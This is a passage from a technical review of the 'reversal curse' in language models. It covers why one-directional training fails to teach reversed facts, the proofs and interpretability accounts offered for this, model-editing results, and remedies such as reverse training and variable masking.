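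A defender of the recall reading can reply that probabilities also depend on the prompt, so a stored link may have no visible effect on the output if the question fails to activate it. Jang and colleagues' result of zero makes this reply more credible, because the capitals were certainly stored in the model. But they scored only whether the right capital ranked first, so the failing prompt may still have made it slightly more likely. Even so, a link that has no detectable effect across ten wordings, or after practice with reverse questions, is hard to distinguish from no link.

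Evidence from a different kind of training also suggests that the reverse fact is missing. Coda-Forno and colleagues trained a model called BERT to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. It then correctly answered 86.4% of reverse questions about invented celebrities. When the training never hid the celebrity's name, so that the model never had to predict it, the score fell to 0%. If the problem were recall, the model must have stored the reverse link in both cases but lost all access to it in one. A simpler explanation is that the link forms when the model has to predict the name.

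### Facts that appear in both orders

If one-way training leaves no reverse link, the obvious explanation for GPT-5's 74% is that its training text contained many of the facts in both orders. Berglund and colleagues point out that this happens even within a single document. An article may say that Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman in space, then begin its next sentence with "As the first woman in space" and repeat her name. A model trained on that passage has learned to go from the description to the name without reversing anything. *RECALL* (2025) likewise credits natural patterns in pretraining text with easing the curse.

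On this account, reverse questions should be hardest when the text about a fact is scarce or lopsided. He, He and colleagues (2025), in *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?*, found a similar pattern in OLMo 2, an open model with published training data. They counted how often names appeared in the data and asked the model to confirm true statements about marriages, siblings, neighbouring places and twinned towns. These relations are symmetric, so the names can be swapped without changing the rest of the wording. When one spouse's name appeared at least 100,000 times and the other's at most 1,000, the 32-billion-parameter model confirmed 70.9% of marriages if the question put the common name first and 45.0% if it put the rare name first. When both names were common, the two orders gave 66.6% and 67.3%, and the difference was not significant.

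These questions test recognition, so recognition can depend on direction after all. Calderon and colleagues may have found similar scores in both directions partly because their test gave the model several options to compare. Alternatively, OLMo 2 may say yes more readily when a sentence begins with a famous name. All the statements were true, so a habit of agreeing would look like knowledge.

He and colleagues suspect that common names tend to come first in sentences, which would give the model more practice in one direction. But they counted names without recording the order in which each pair appeared. A famous name could also be a better cue than an obscure one, whatever the order. The results are therefore consistent with the both-orders explanation but don't establish it.

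The same uncertainty affects Calderon and colleagues' findings on popularity. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 99.5% of facts from the most visited fifth of Wikipedia pages and 94.5% from the least visited fifth. Of the encoded facts, it knew 84.6% in the popular group and 63.3% in the other. Calderon and colleagues conclude that rare facts are stored in the model but hard to recall. Because a fact counts as known only if the model can also answer it in reverse, some of the shortfall could instead come from rare facts that appeared in only one order in the training data. They analysed popularity and direction separately, so their figures don't show how much of the shortfall this explains.

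When training presented a fact in only one order, as with the invented celebrities, the reverse fact is therefore more likely to be missing than stored but hard to recall. For well-known facts, a large model has probably learned many reverse links from other sentences, some of them weak, so a failure to answer may well be a failure of recall. Calderon and colleagues go too far when they describe the whole reversal curse this way. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own documents, where each fact may appear only once and in one order, will probably see results closer to those for Daphne Barrington than to GPT-5's 74%.

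## Why does training on one direction leave the other untaught?

A model trained on a fact in only one order probably never forms the reverse link. This is because of how training changes the weights, and a model small enough to work through by hand shows the basic effect.

### A toy model with sixteen weights

Imagine a model that knows four entities, $a_1$, $a_2$, $b_1$ and $b_2$. It sees one of them and predicts which comes next. Its weights form a table $W$ with a column for each entity as input and a row for each entity as output, so $W_{yx}$ is the score of output $y$ after input $x$. The softmax formula, which language models also use, turns the scores into probabilities:

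$$p(y\mid x)=\frac{e^{W_{yx}}}{\sum_{z}e^{W_{zx}}}$$

All sixteen weights start at zero, so every entity has a probability of 25% after any input.

The training data is a single fact, "$a_1$ leads to $b_1$". The loss is $-\log p(b_1\mid a_1)$, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ changes the scores in the $a_1$ column by

$$\Delta W_{y a_1}=\eta\,\bigl(t_y-p(y\mid a_1)\bigr)$$

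where $t_y$ is 1 for the right answer, $b_1$, and 0 for the other three. At a learning rate of 1, the score of $b_1$ rises by 0.75 and the others fall by 0.25:

| Output | Input $a_1$ | Input $a_2$ | Input $b_1$ | Input $b_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $a_2$ | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b_1$ | 0.75 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $b_2$ | −0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The forward probability is now

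$$p(b_1\mid a_1)=\frac{e^{0.75}}{e^{0.75}+3e^{-0.25}}\approx 0.475$$

so one step has raised it from 25% to about 48%. A second step would raise it to about 65%, and enough steps would bring it close to 100%.

When the question is reversed, the input is $b_1$, so the model uses the $b_1$ column. That column still contains only zeros, so $a_1$ gets a probability of 25%, the same as every other option. More training on the same fact won't help, because the loss depends only on the $a_1$ column. Berglund and colleagues found this pattern in GPT-3, where the right name was no more probable than a random one.

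Training the toy model on other pairs in both directions doesn't help either. Training on "$a_2$ leads to $b_2$" and "$b_2$ leads to $a_2$" changes the columns for $a_2$ and $b_2$ but leaves the $b_1$ column at zero. Only an example that makes the model predict something from $b_1$ would change that column. Jeon and colleagues explain that models trained to fill in hidden words are less prone to the curse partly because they get such examples.

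The toy model is more limited than a real network, though, because each input has its own column, so nothing the model learns about one entity can affect its answers about another. In a real network, all facts pass through the same weights, and training on one sentence slightly changes the model's predictions about many others. Those changes might add up to a reverse link.

### Proofs for slightly larger models

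Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, proved that the toy result survives in some models that share weights. The simplest of these represents each token as a fixed vector of $d$ random numbers and gives output $y$ after input $x$ the score

$$\ell(y\mid x)=x^{\top}\Theta\,y$$

where $\Theta$ is the matrix that training adjusts. If each vector were all zeros except for a single 1 in its own position, $\Theta$ would be the toy model's table with rows and columns swapped. Random vectors overlap a little, so training on one pair also shifts the scores of others, but the overlap shrinks as $d$ grows.

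The training data contains many pairs in both orders and one pair in the forward order only. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be the training loss and $\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}$ the loss on the missing reverse. If $d$ is large enough and the weights start out small, then with high probability, at every time $t$,

$$\frac{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(t)}{\mathcal{L}^{\text{rev}}(0)}\;\ge\;\left(\frac{\mathcal{L}(t)}{\mathcal{L}(0)}\right)^{\epsilon}$$

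The exponent $\epsilon$ can be as close to zero as one likes if $d$ is large enough. With $\epsilon=0.01$, for example, training that cuts the forward loss to a thousandth of its starting value leaves the reverse loss at no less than 93% of its starting value. A similar result holds for weights from earlier training, provided that the model starts near chance on the new pairs. Fine-tuning a pretrained model on invented celebrities roughly fits this case.

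Zhu and colleagues then analysed a single-layer version of the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Each training sentence has three tokens: entity A, a relation and entity B. As training continues, the probability of the right answer approaches 1 in the trained direction but never exceeds $1/M$ in the untrained direction, where $M$ is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They attribute this to weight asymmetry, meaning that training raises the effective weight from A to B without raising the one from B to A.

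The proof assumes that the weights start at exactly zero, that the model learns from one example at a time, and that the last token in the prompt can't attend to itself. That last token is the relation, so the model's answer depends only on the entity, and it would give the same answer to "Tom is the parent of" and "Tom is the child of". A model that ignores the relation can't learn that two relations are inverses, so the theorem is little evidence about whether a model that uses the relation could.

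Experiments in the same paper partly fill this gap. Zhu and colleagues trained a 24-layer transformer on 140 pairs in both orders and 60 pairs in one order, representing each entity as a single token. Averaged over ten runs, the model learned the training sentences almost perfectly but did no better than a uniform guess on the 60 missing reversals. The weights showed the predicted asymmetry, as they were large for every link covered in training and near zero for the rest.

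Ma and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different route. Their Theorem 3.3 doesn't follow training step by step. It describes where training ends up, using an earlier result that gradient descent on this kind of one-layer transformer tends towards the smallest weights that do the job. If $W$ is the product of the model's output and value matrices, the direction in which training takes it solves

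$$\min_W \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert W\rVert_{\star}^{2}\quad\text{such that}\quad h(W)\ge 1\ \text{for every training example}$$

Here $\lVert W\rVert_{\star}$ is the nuclear norm, the sum of the matrix's singular values and a measure of its size. The margin $h$ is the score of the right answer minus the score of a wrong one. Suppose training covers only forward facts, each leading from some $a_i$ to its partner $b_i$. Then, by the theorem, the margin between the right $a$ and any other $a$ is exactly zero for every reverse question, so the model has no basis for choosing among them.

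One block of $W$ holds the links from $a$'s to $b$'s, and a separate block holds the links from $b$'s to $a$'s. To fit the forward facts, the first block must give the right partners higher weights than the wrong ones. Nothing in the training data requires this of the second block, and unequal weights there would increase the norm, so the solution with the smallest norm gives right and wrong partners equal weights in that block. When Ma and colleagues trained such a model on ten pairs, the weights matched the theorem's prediction.

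Ma and colleagues had to assume a lot: each entity has its own fixed vector, attention always weighs the entity and the relation equally, and the minimization problem has a single best solution. They also assume that the vector for the inverse relation is exactly the negative of the vector for the forward relation. This makes the task easier, because the model doesn't have to learn how "husband" and "wife" are connected, but it still can't reverse a fact.

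Both proofs concern what gradient descent does with one-way data, and neither shows that a transformer is unable to store a reverse link. Ma and colleagues' matrix has room for one, and they prove that adding apparently empty statements, such as "The name of Alice is Alice", is enough to fill it in.

### Facts as entries in a look-up table

Researchers who study how language models work internally were less surprised by the reversal curse than most. In the online discussion of the paper by Berglund and colleagues, one commenter argued that a model stores a fact as an entry in a look-up table. On this view, mapping input A to output B takes a different mechanism from mapping B to A, and the commenter saw no reasonable way for a model to make the two symmetrical.

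A transformer has parts that could work like this. Between its attention steps, which move information from one token to another, it has feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. Coda-Forno and colleagues note that these layers can function as key-value memories. Each unit in the layer has a key, which is a pattern it responds to, and a value, which is a vector it adds to the hidden state. If unit $i$ responds with strength $\alpha_i$ and has the value $v_i$, the layer produces

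$$\sum_i \alpha_i v_i$$

To store the name of Tom Cruise's mother, the model needs keys that respond to his name and values that make "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" a likely output. To answer who her son is, it needs keys that respond to her name, and training on "Tom Cruise's mother is Mary Lee Pfeiffer" doesn't push the model to develop them. Even when Coda-Forno and colleagues used training methods that let models answer in both directions, the hidden states for a fact and its reverse remained far apart, which suggests that the models stored them separately.

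Another commenter suggested that one-way look-up might be an advantage, because learning which relations still hold when the names are swapped is complicated. A member of the research team replied that some link from B to A would be useful even when the relation doesn't hold in reverse. If A is B's mother, B probably knows A, and sentences that mention B are more likely to mention A. The fine-tuned models hadn't learned even this loose association, and the risk of invalid reversals doesn't explain why.

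### Changing a fact in one direction

If facts are entries in a table, it should be possible to change one entry and leave its reverse alone. Model editing, which changes a single fact in a trained model without retraining the whole model, offers a way to check. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (Xu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) tested nine editing methods on six models. One edit makes Paris the capital of England. The edited model should complete "Paris is the capital of" with "England" and, when asked for the capital of England, answer Paris instead of London. Xu and colleagues used only edits where the original model gave the old answer to the reverse question.

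These are results for Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters, in percent:

| Method | Edited direction | Reverse, open question | Reverse, yes or no |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 96.41 | 0.26 | 9.37 |
| ROME | 98.69 | 0.24 | 34.86 |
| AlphaEdit | 98.45 | 0.88 | 30.24 |
| WISE | 98.58 | 4.08 | 41.22 |
| IKE | 97.99 | 51.78 | 76.83 |

ROME and AlphaEdit locate the weights that seem to hold a fact and overwrite them, while WISE stores its edits in an added memory. IKE leaves the model unchanged and puts the new fact in the prompt with worked examples. Its much better reverse scores are therefore another case of models reversing facts that appear in the prompt. Qwen-3, a more recent model, gave almost the same results as Llama 3.

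The yes-or-no scores are higher than the open-question scores. But like multiple-choice scores, they are weak evidence of a reverse link, because the question already names Paris.

The design of the editing tools doesn't seem to fully explain the failure. ROME targets the place where the model looks up the subject of a sentence, so we would expect it to change only what follows from that subject. But fine-tuning has no such target, and it did just as badly on open questions.

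A more serious worry is that the old fact is still there. After an edit with ROME that made Hoagy Carmichael the songwriter of "Tainted Love", the model named him in the forward direction but still gave the original answer, Ed Cobb, when the question started from the song. A new reverse link would show up in these scores only if it were strong enough to outweigh the old one. Xu and colleagues therefore also measured the probabilities of both answers. With most methods, the new answer to the reverse question became no more probable, and sometimes less, while the old answer's probability hardly changed. They conclude that models encode the edited fact in one direction, rather than merely failing to recall it in the other.

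The same thing happens with definitions. Xu and colleagues replaced the definitions of concepts and asked yes-or-no questions about the reversed statements. ROME installed the new definition in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 99.8% of the time, but the edited model judged only 37.74% of the reversed statements correctly.

A model that can predict in any order may still have this problem. *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studies diffusion language models, which generate text by filling in masked words. It distinguishes reverse predictions that the architecture allows from those that an edit actually affects. An edit keyed to one side of a statement can fail to take effect when the question starts from the other side.

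### One person, two representations

The look-up account explains why a single fact stays one-way, but not why a model that has seen many facts in both orders never learns a general rule for reversing them. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, argue that the model can't learn the rule because it doesn't represent someone named at the start of one sentence and at the end of another as the same person.

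The binding problem is an old question in cognitive science and neuroscience about how a brain combines scattered information into a single perception or concept. A language model has to solve a version of it. When it reads "Tom Smith's wife is", its lower layers combine the tokens of the name into a representation of Tom Smith. When it is about to produce "Mary Stone", its upper layers form a representation of her. If a later prompt begins with "Mary Stone's husband is", the lower layers also build a representation of her, but nothing forces it to match the one formed when she was the answer. Wang and Sun call this mismatch inconsistency, and a model that has it in effect treats the Mary Stone in each sentence as a different woman.

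If they are right, the curse should go away when each entity has only one representation. To test this, they replaced names with embeddings, giving each entity and relation a single vector that the model learns during training. They trained ordinary transformers on six pairs of inverse relations. The training data contained every fact in both directions for one group of entities, and only one direction of each fact, chosen at random, for another. After training, the models had to supply the missing directions.

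Wang and Sun scored the answers by mean reciprocal rank. The model ranks all possible answers from most to least probable, and each question contributes one divided by the rank of the right answer:

$$\text{MRR}=\frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q\in Q}\frac{1}{\text{rank}_q}$$

Here $Q$ is the set of questions. A model that always ranks the right answer first scores 1, and one that always ranks it second scores 0.5. The transformers scored between 0.810 and 0.975, depending on their depth and on how many entities they had learned from. Even at 0.810, the right answer came first at least 62% of the time, because a question adds at most 0.5 to the average when the right answer isn't first. Each score comes from the point in training where the model did best on the test questions. This inflates the scores somewhat, but the gap between them and the near-zero scores of earlier experiments is far too large to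 be explained this way.

They then gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, with each token shared by ten entities. The facts were otherwise of the same kind, and the models were still ordinary transformers, but accuracy on the missing directions fell to 0.0%. Changing the models' depth or using the same embeddings for input and output tokens made no difference.

Wang and Sun's result is hard to explain by the direction of training alone, because next-token prediction is equally one-way with and without names. It also conflicts with Zhu and colleagues' 24-layer experiment, in which each entity was a single token and the model still failed at reversal. Zhu and colleagues used a few hundred sentences, while Wang and Sun had thousands of entities and trained for three million steps. But quantity is unlikely to fully explain the conflict, since the small models of Lampinen,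 Engelcke and colleagues also had thousands of reversed examples and still failed. Nobody seems to have tested these differences one at a time to find out which matters.

### Interference between names

Wang and Sun blame a further problem, which they call entanglement. When two names overlap, learning about one person also changes the model's representation of the other. The key-value picture shows how. Suppose that a feed-forward layer builds the representations of two people from the same values $v_i$:

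$$a=\sum_i\alpha_i v_i\qquad\qquad b=\sum_i\beta_i v_i$$

Training can't adjust $a$ and $b$ directly. It can only adjust the shared $v_i$, and if the responses $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$ stay fixed for the moment, one step changes $a$ by

$$\Delta a=-\eta\,\lVert\alpha\rVert^{2}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial a}\;-\;\eta\,(\alpha^{\top}\beta)\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial b}$$

The first term is the change that would reduce the loss for $a$. The second is an adjustment for $b$, and its size depends on $\alpha^{\top}\beta$, which measures how much the two names activate the same units. If $\lVert\alpha\rVert^{2}$ is 1 and $\alpha^{\top}\beta$ is 0.5, half of the adjustment for $b$ is also applied to $a$. This overlap would make it hard for the model to learn separately about two people called Smith, even if they have nothing else in common.

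To separate the effects of inconsistency and entanglement, Wang and Sun built a model without the inconsistency. It uses a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which predicts a representation of the missing item instead of its tokens. A recognition module turns a name into a vector. A semantic module takes the vectors for the subject and the relation and predicts the vector for the object. Training pushes the prediction closer to the object's actual vector than to the vectors of other entities in the same batch. The recognition module produces an entity's vector whether the entity is the subject or the object, so both roles share one representation.

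With one layer in each module, the JEPA model reached a mean reciprocal rank of 0.864 on named entities. Adding layers lowered the score, to 0.230 with three recognition layers and eighteen semantic ones. This decline did not occur when each entity had its own embedding, so the names probably caused it. Wang and Sun's theory predicts this effect if the interference builds up from layer to layer. Scores also fell when more entities shared each name token, and some of the deeper models scored close to zero when twenty entities shared each one.

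A wider network, which has more room to keep names apart, did only slightly better. A memory layer, which in effect gives each name its own entry, helped much more, although it had about as many effective parameters as the wide recognition module it replaced. Adding a memory layer to an ordinary transformer didn't help. Inconsistency therefore seems to be the main obstacle in these experiments, and entanglement seems to matter only after inconsistency is fixed.

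Ma and colleagues also found that a model's ability to reverse facts about people depended on the names used. After fine-tuning on data that included the added statements, a pretrained model reversed nearly all facts about people whose names were one-token numbers, but only about 10% when the names had three tokens.

Wang and Sun also give an example of a use for reversal besides answering trivia. A model that has stored "X equals 5", "Y equals 3" and "X plus Y equals Z" can add the two numbers, but to give Z the value 8 it must turn "8 equals Z" into "Z equals 8". Their JEPA model with a memory layer scored 0.718 on single-step problems like this, while ordinary transformers failed.

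The binding explanation is a conjecture, and the proposed remedy depends heavily on information from the designers and on how the data is set up. The designers have to tell the JEPA model where the entities are in each sentence. The memory layer works because each entity in the data has exactly one name, and the layer would make it harder to learn that "Mary Stone" and "Mrs Smith" are the same person.

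### Which explanation fits best?

According to the proofs, the look-up account and the binding hypothesis, training an ordinary model on an isolated fact strengthens a path from A as input to B as output, and a question that starts from B doesn't use that path. All three also fit the finding that models succeed when the sentence is in their prompt, where attention can go back to it. They differ over whether a model trained on next-token prediction could ever learn to do better on reversed questions.

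In *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) found that a model could infer a missing fact from its reverse. They trained transformers from scratch on short sentences about 1,000 invented families of ten people each, such as "Emily Scott Wall husband Julian Scott Wall". For half of the families, they left out every sentence that named someone's father or mother. The models could still work out the missing parents from the sentences that named those parents' sons and daughters.

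The difference came from weight decay, a standard technique that shrinks the weights a little at every step and so discourages a model from memorizing each fact separately. Kim and colleagues trained 27 models, three at each of nine settings. All learned the training sentences perfectly, but those with weight decay below 1 consistently failed on the missing parents. Above 1, some still failed and others became almost perfect, even though models at the same setting differed only in their random starting point.

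The successful models had organized their knowledge differently. In their middle layers, one could tell whether a relation $r$ held between a subject $s$ and an object $o$ from a score of the form

$$f_r(s,o)=s^{\top}M_r\,o$$

where $s$ and $o$ are the model's vectors for the two people and $M_r$ is a matrix for the relation. This test identified the right person more than 95% of the time at its best, against a third for guessing within the family. It found no such structure in the models that failed. Swapping the rows and columns of the matrix for "husband" also gave a matrix that worked for "wife", which is what reversal needs, because

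$$s^{\top}M_r\,o=o^{\top}M_r^{\top}s$$

If a model uses the transpose $M_r^{\top}$ for the inverse relation and the same vector for a person in either role, a fact and its reverse always get the same score. Training on "Alice's husband is Bob" can then adjust the vectors for Alice and Bob, and the model uses the same adjusted vectors when the question starts from Bob.

This suggests why the proofs are so negative. Zhu and colleagues' first model and Ma and colleagues' transformer both fix the entity vectors in advance, and Zhu and colleagues' transformer directly adjusts a table of scores between tokens. None of these models can store a fact by changing the vectors of the people involved, so they must store it in a matrix, where each direction has a separate entry. The proofs are sound, but their assumptions exclude the kind of solution that Kim and colleagues found.

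Kim and colleagues' results also conflict with those of Wang and Sun, who report complete failure whenever ordinary transformers learn from names. Some of Kim and colleagues' models succeeded, even though they learned from names of several tokens, with each family name shared by ten people. Weight decay may explain the difference, since Kim and colleagues' models would probably also have failed at the 0.25 that Wang and Sun used. The shared family names may also have made the task easier by narrowing the answer to ten people before the model had to reverse anything. Wang and Sun seem to be right that a model needs one representation for each entity, but wrong to suggest that ordinary training on names can't produce it.

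Kim and colleagues also tested this by editing facts. They fine-tuned models one layer at a time to change who a woman's husband was, then asked about the new husband's wife and children. Models that had learned to reverse facts usually updated these answers too. The other models learned the edit almost perfectly but changed almost none of the related facts, as did Llama 3 in Xu and colleagues' experiments. Large pretrained models may therefore lack this structure for most of what they know, although some editing methods might also damage it. Kim and colleagues did not test large pretrained models for it.

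## Which remedies work, and what do they change inside the model?

Ordinary training doesn't teach the reverse link, so researchers have taught it separately by adding text in the other order and by changing what the model has to predict. On invented facts, both approaches can raise reverse accuracy from zero to well above 80%. They work less well on real text, and it is unclear whether they improve the model's understanding of reversal.

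### Training on backwards text

In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) train the model on every text twice, once as written and once backwards. The model still predicts the next token from left to right, but in the backwards copy it has to predict the start of each sentence from the end. They compare the backwards text to a second language that the model learns alongside the first.

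There are several ways to turn a sentence around. Here are three of them, applied to "Cruise was born in Syracuse to Mary Lee Pfeiffer":

| Method | Backwards version |
|---|---|
| Word by word | Pfeiffer Lee Mary to Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Names intact | Mary Lee Pfeiffer to Syracuse in born was Cruise |
| Random segments | to Mary Lee Pfeiffer / born in Syracuse / Cruise was |

The second method needs a separate program to find the names. The third cuts the text at random, in different places each time the model trains on it, and puts a marker where the table has a slash.

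Some ways of reversing the training text work much better than others. In a test with names made of code words, the training data contained every forward pair and half of the reverse pairs. Ordinary training scored 0% on the other half. Reversing the text word by word scored 95.8% when names had two words but only 2.0% when they had five, probably because the model had learned the names backwards and couldn't put the words back in order. Reversing the text but keeping names intact scored 100% at every length, as did reversing it in random segments, as long as a segment could be as long as a name.

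Golovneva and colleagues then used the invented biographies from Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments. Given all six details about a person, a model trained on backwards text with names kept intact produced the full name 99.0% of the time. Given only the birth date, it scored 0.0%, and no other method did better. In the backwards text, the name comes after all six details, so the model learns to predict it from all of them together. Reverse training therefore teaches one additional order, but doesn't let the model start from just any detail.

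Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on invented celebrities showed similar limits. When the original text put names first, reversing the text but keeping names intact raised reverse accuracy from 0.0% to 89.7%, and reversing it in random segments raised accuracy to 99.0%. When descriptions came first, the reverse test required the model to produce a whole description from a name. Keeping names intact barely helped, because this still scrambled the description, but reversing random segments raised the score from 4.0% to 70.0%.

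They also tried the method in pretraining, with models of 1.4 billion parameters. One was trained on two trillion tokens of ordinary text, and another on one trillion tokens in both directions. Given a parent's name and ten tries, the second model named the celebrity child 10.4% of the time, compared with 3.9% for the first. Both scores are low because the models were small and could recall little about celebrities in either direction. On standard benchmarks, the reverse-trained model averaged 47.6% and the ordinary one 49.4%. An ordinary model trained on the same trillion tokens only once averaged 47.5%, so adding the backwards copy didn't lower benchmark scores, but using that computing time on new text would have improved them more.

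Reversing the order of names in training data can also teach a model false facts. In *The Factorization Curse*, Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024) trained models on chains in which A leads to B and B leads to C, then asked what came before or after B. When the training data included unmarked chains with the names in reverse order, the model drew the wrong inference 44% of the time. Adding markers around the reversed chains eliminated these errors.

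### Getting reversals from a model

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues avoid backwards text by using models' existing ability to reverse and draw inferences from sentences in the prompt. Before fine-tuning, they ask a language model to write down what follows from the training data, and they add its answers to the data. In one prompt, they give the model a single sentence and ask for rewordings and reversals, with examples such as turning "trillips are taller than zax" into "zax are shorter than trillips". In another, they give it the entire training set, followed by one document from that set, and ask for every consequence it can find.

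Fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on the enlarged set of invented celebrities raised its score on reversed facts from near zero to near the maximum. The test only compared the probabilities of four names, so the high score doesn't show that the model could recall every name unaided. On the data built from nonsense words such as "gruds" and "abmes", fine-tuning on the enlarged set often worked better than putting the original data in the prompt. The fine-tuned model still did poorly on questions about categories that had only one fact in the training data.

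This method needs the original sentence. If a model learned a fact somewhere in its pretraining data, there may be no sentence at hand to reverse. Seo and Lim (2026), in *Distilling Directional Verification*, get around this by asking the model only forward questions. To find the child $c$ of a parent $p$, they go through a list of candidates and score each one by

$$\kappa(p,c)=\frac{1}{|p|}\log P(p\mid \text{“}c\text{'s parent is”})$$

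where $|p|$ is the number of tokens in the parent's name. They average the scores from four models and take the candidate with the highest average. For Susana Dosamantes, this correctly picked her daughter, the singer Paulina Rubio. Asking the models how probable each name was after "Susana Dosamantes's child is" picked the actor Diego Luna, partly because his name is more probable to begin with.

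In a test with 1,390 parents, forward scoring chose a correct child for 90.7% of them, and reverse scoring with a standard correction for common names did so for 75.2%. Seo and Lim then trained small models on the chosen answers. Models trained on the forward-scored answers named a correct child for 78.0% of the parents, and those trained on the reverse-scored answers did so for 63.3%. The models answered the same questions they had trained on, so these scores measure how well they memorized the supplied answers, including the wrong ones.

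Forward scoring works only if the models know the fact from child to parent. Most of these facts concerned well-known children. When Seo and Lim collected facts about well-known parents with obscure children, sentences starting with the parent became more reliable than those starting with the child. They suggest that text about a famous person tends to make that person the subject of the sentence. This fits the view that models answer reverse questions about real facts well when their training data happened to state those facts in that order.

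### Predicting words in any order

Kitouni and colleagues blame the training objective instead of the data. A model can predict the tokens of a text in any order, and for a text of two tokens there are two ways to calculate its probability:

$$p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)=p(x_2)\,p(x_1\mid x_2)$$

The two sides are equal for true probabilities, but training a model on the left side doesn't ensure that it gets the right side correct. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse. Their remedy is to train on every order, which means minimizing

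$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\sum_{t=1}^{D}\log p\bigl(x_{\sigma(t)}\mid x_{\sigma(1)},\dots,x_{\sigma(t-1)}\bigr)$$

where $D$ is the number of tokens and $\sigma$ is a random ordering of them. In practice, they hide a random share of the tokens, anywhere from almost none to all, and the model fills them in. Older masked models such as BERT hide a fixed share, often 15%. Kitouni and colleagues argue that this is too little for long names, because some of the name usually stays visible and gives the rest away.

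In a simple task with artificial tokens, variable masking scored 100% in both directions. Next-token prediction scored 100% forwards and 0% backwards, while fixed masking did poorly in both. In a set of 10,000 invented biographies, variable masking recovered 68% of full names from birth dates alone, which reverse training couldn't do at all on a larger set of the same kind. But backward accuracy improved slowly and was still rising long after forward accuracy had reached 100%.

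The gains were much smaller on real Wikipedia passages. Models with 100 million parameters, trained from scratch, correctly answered 7.9% of backward questions with variable masking and 4.3% with next-token prediction. Forward accuracy fell from 14% to 11%. Kitouni and colleagues say this is because guessing a distant word from scattered context is much harder than guessing the next one.

Lv, Zhang and colleagues (2023) make a cleaner comparison in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse*. They used GLM, a model that can train either by predicting the next token or by filling in blanks. After fine-tuning on the same celebrity descriptions, all with the name first, the 2-billion-parameter version scored 0% on reverse questions with next-token prediction and 88% with blank-filling. Since only the training objective changed, it must have caused the difference.

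Lv and colleagues then adapted Llama, which had been trained only to predict the next token. In half of the fine-tuning steps, they let each token attend to later tokens as well as earlier ones and hid 15% of the tokens for the model to predict. The other half used ordinary next-token prediction so the model could still write normally. Reverse accuracy rose from 0% to 68.3% in the 7-billion-parameter model and to 71.7% in the 13-billion-parameter model. A fixed masking rate can therefore work, at least in a model with extensive earlier training.

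The method helped little with celebrities whose descriptions came before their names. Training made the right description more probable when the model was given the name, but the model still rarely produced it. Accuracy rose only from 5.3% to 6.5% on mathematics problems rewritten so that the model was given the answer and had to find one of the original numbers.

### Why filling in blanks helps with reverse questions

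Masked diffusion models, which train by filling in blanks, suffer less from the reversal curse than autoregressive models do. The usual explanation is that hiding "Alice" in "Alice's child is Bob" teaches the model to predict "Alice" from "Bob".

Jeon and colleagues point out a gap in this explanation. In the training sentence, the blank comes before "Bob", but in the reverse question, "Bob's parent is", it comes after. Learning to fill the first blank with "Alice" needn't help the model fill the second, and nothing in the training objective links the two.

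Their answer is that the model's architecture links them. In a diffusion model with one layer, a visible token $B$ at position $j$ adds the following amount to the score of $A$ at a blank in position $i$:

$$\alpha_{i,j}\,Y_{A,B}$$

Here $\alpha_{i,j}$ is the attention from the blank to $B$, and $Y_{A,B}$ is how strongly $B$ supports the answer $A$. In most current models, a token's position affects how much attention it receives but not the information it passes on, so $Y_{A,B}$ is the same on either side of the blank. Training the model to fill in "Alice" in the original sentence increases $Y_{A,B}$, which also increases support for "Alice" in the reverse question if the blank attends to Bob. In the toy model with sixteen weights, $Y_{A,B}$ corresponds to the weight from $b_1$ to $a_1$, which next-token training left at zero.

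Jeon and colleagues prove that a small enough training step on these shared weights reduces the loss on the reverse question. They also prove, under strong statistical assumptions, that the attention scores for the two arrangements tend to rise and fall together.

To test the theory, the researchers trained one-layer models on sequences in which a lowercase letter always came before its capital, then tested them in the reverse order. Diffusion models gave the right lowercase letter 34% to 56% of the time, depending on sequence length, while autoregressive models scored 0%. The researchers also changed how the diffusion model represents position. For sequences of ten tokens, reverse accuracy was 11.5% with a method that mixes position into the information each token passes on. It was 43.1% with RoPE, the most common method in current models, and 99.8% with ALiBi, which only adjusts attention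 according to distance. This is good evidence for the theory, because the theory predicts this ranking and the researchers changed nothing else.

The theory explains what happens when the words change places, but not how a model learns that "parent" is the inverse of "child". Jeon and colleagues acknowledge this and also leave open when the shared weights might lead to invalid reversals. If the name "Bob" makes the answer "Alice" more likely whatever the question, the model might name her as his child when she is his parent. Kitouni and colleagues' variable masking produced no false reversals in their chains, so this error isn't inevitable.

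Larger models behave roughly as the theory predicts. When Jeon and colleagues fine-tuned LLaDA, a large diffusion model, on parent-child facts in one order, the right answer to the reverse question steadily became more probable, though it stayed less probable than the forward answer. But *Factual Access States in Diffusion Language Models* notes that reversal failures persist in diffusion models, and says one proposed cause is that names are split into several tokens.

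Seo and Lim, by contrast, found almost no benefit from variable masking. They used it to train a 4-billion-parameter model on real parent-child facts, without supplying any reverse answers. The model named the right child 1.8% of the time, compared with 1.6% without this training. They conclude that training in any order isn't enough. However, their main training method hides only the answer, which in a forward example is the parent. If the variable masking also left the child's name visible, the model never practised predicting it, so its failure would be unsurprising.

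### Adding statements that seem empty

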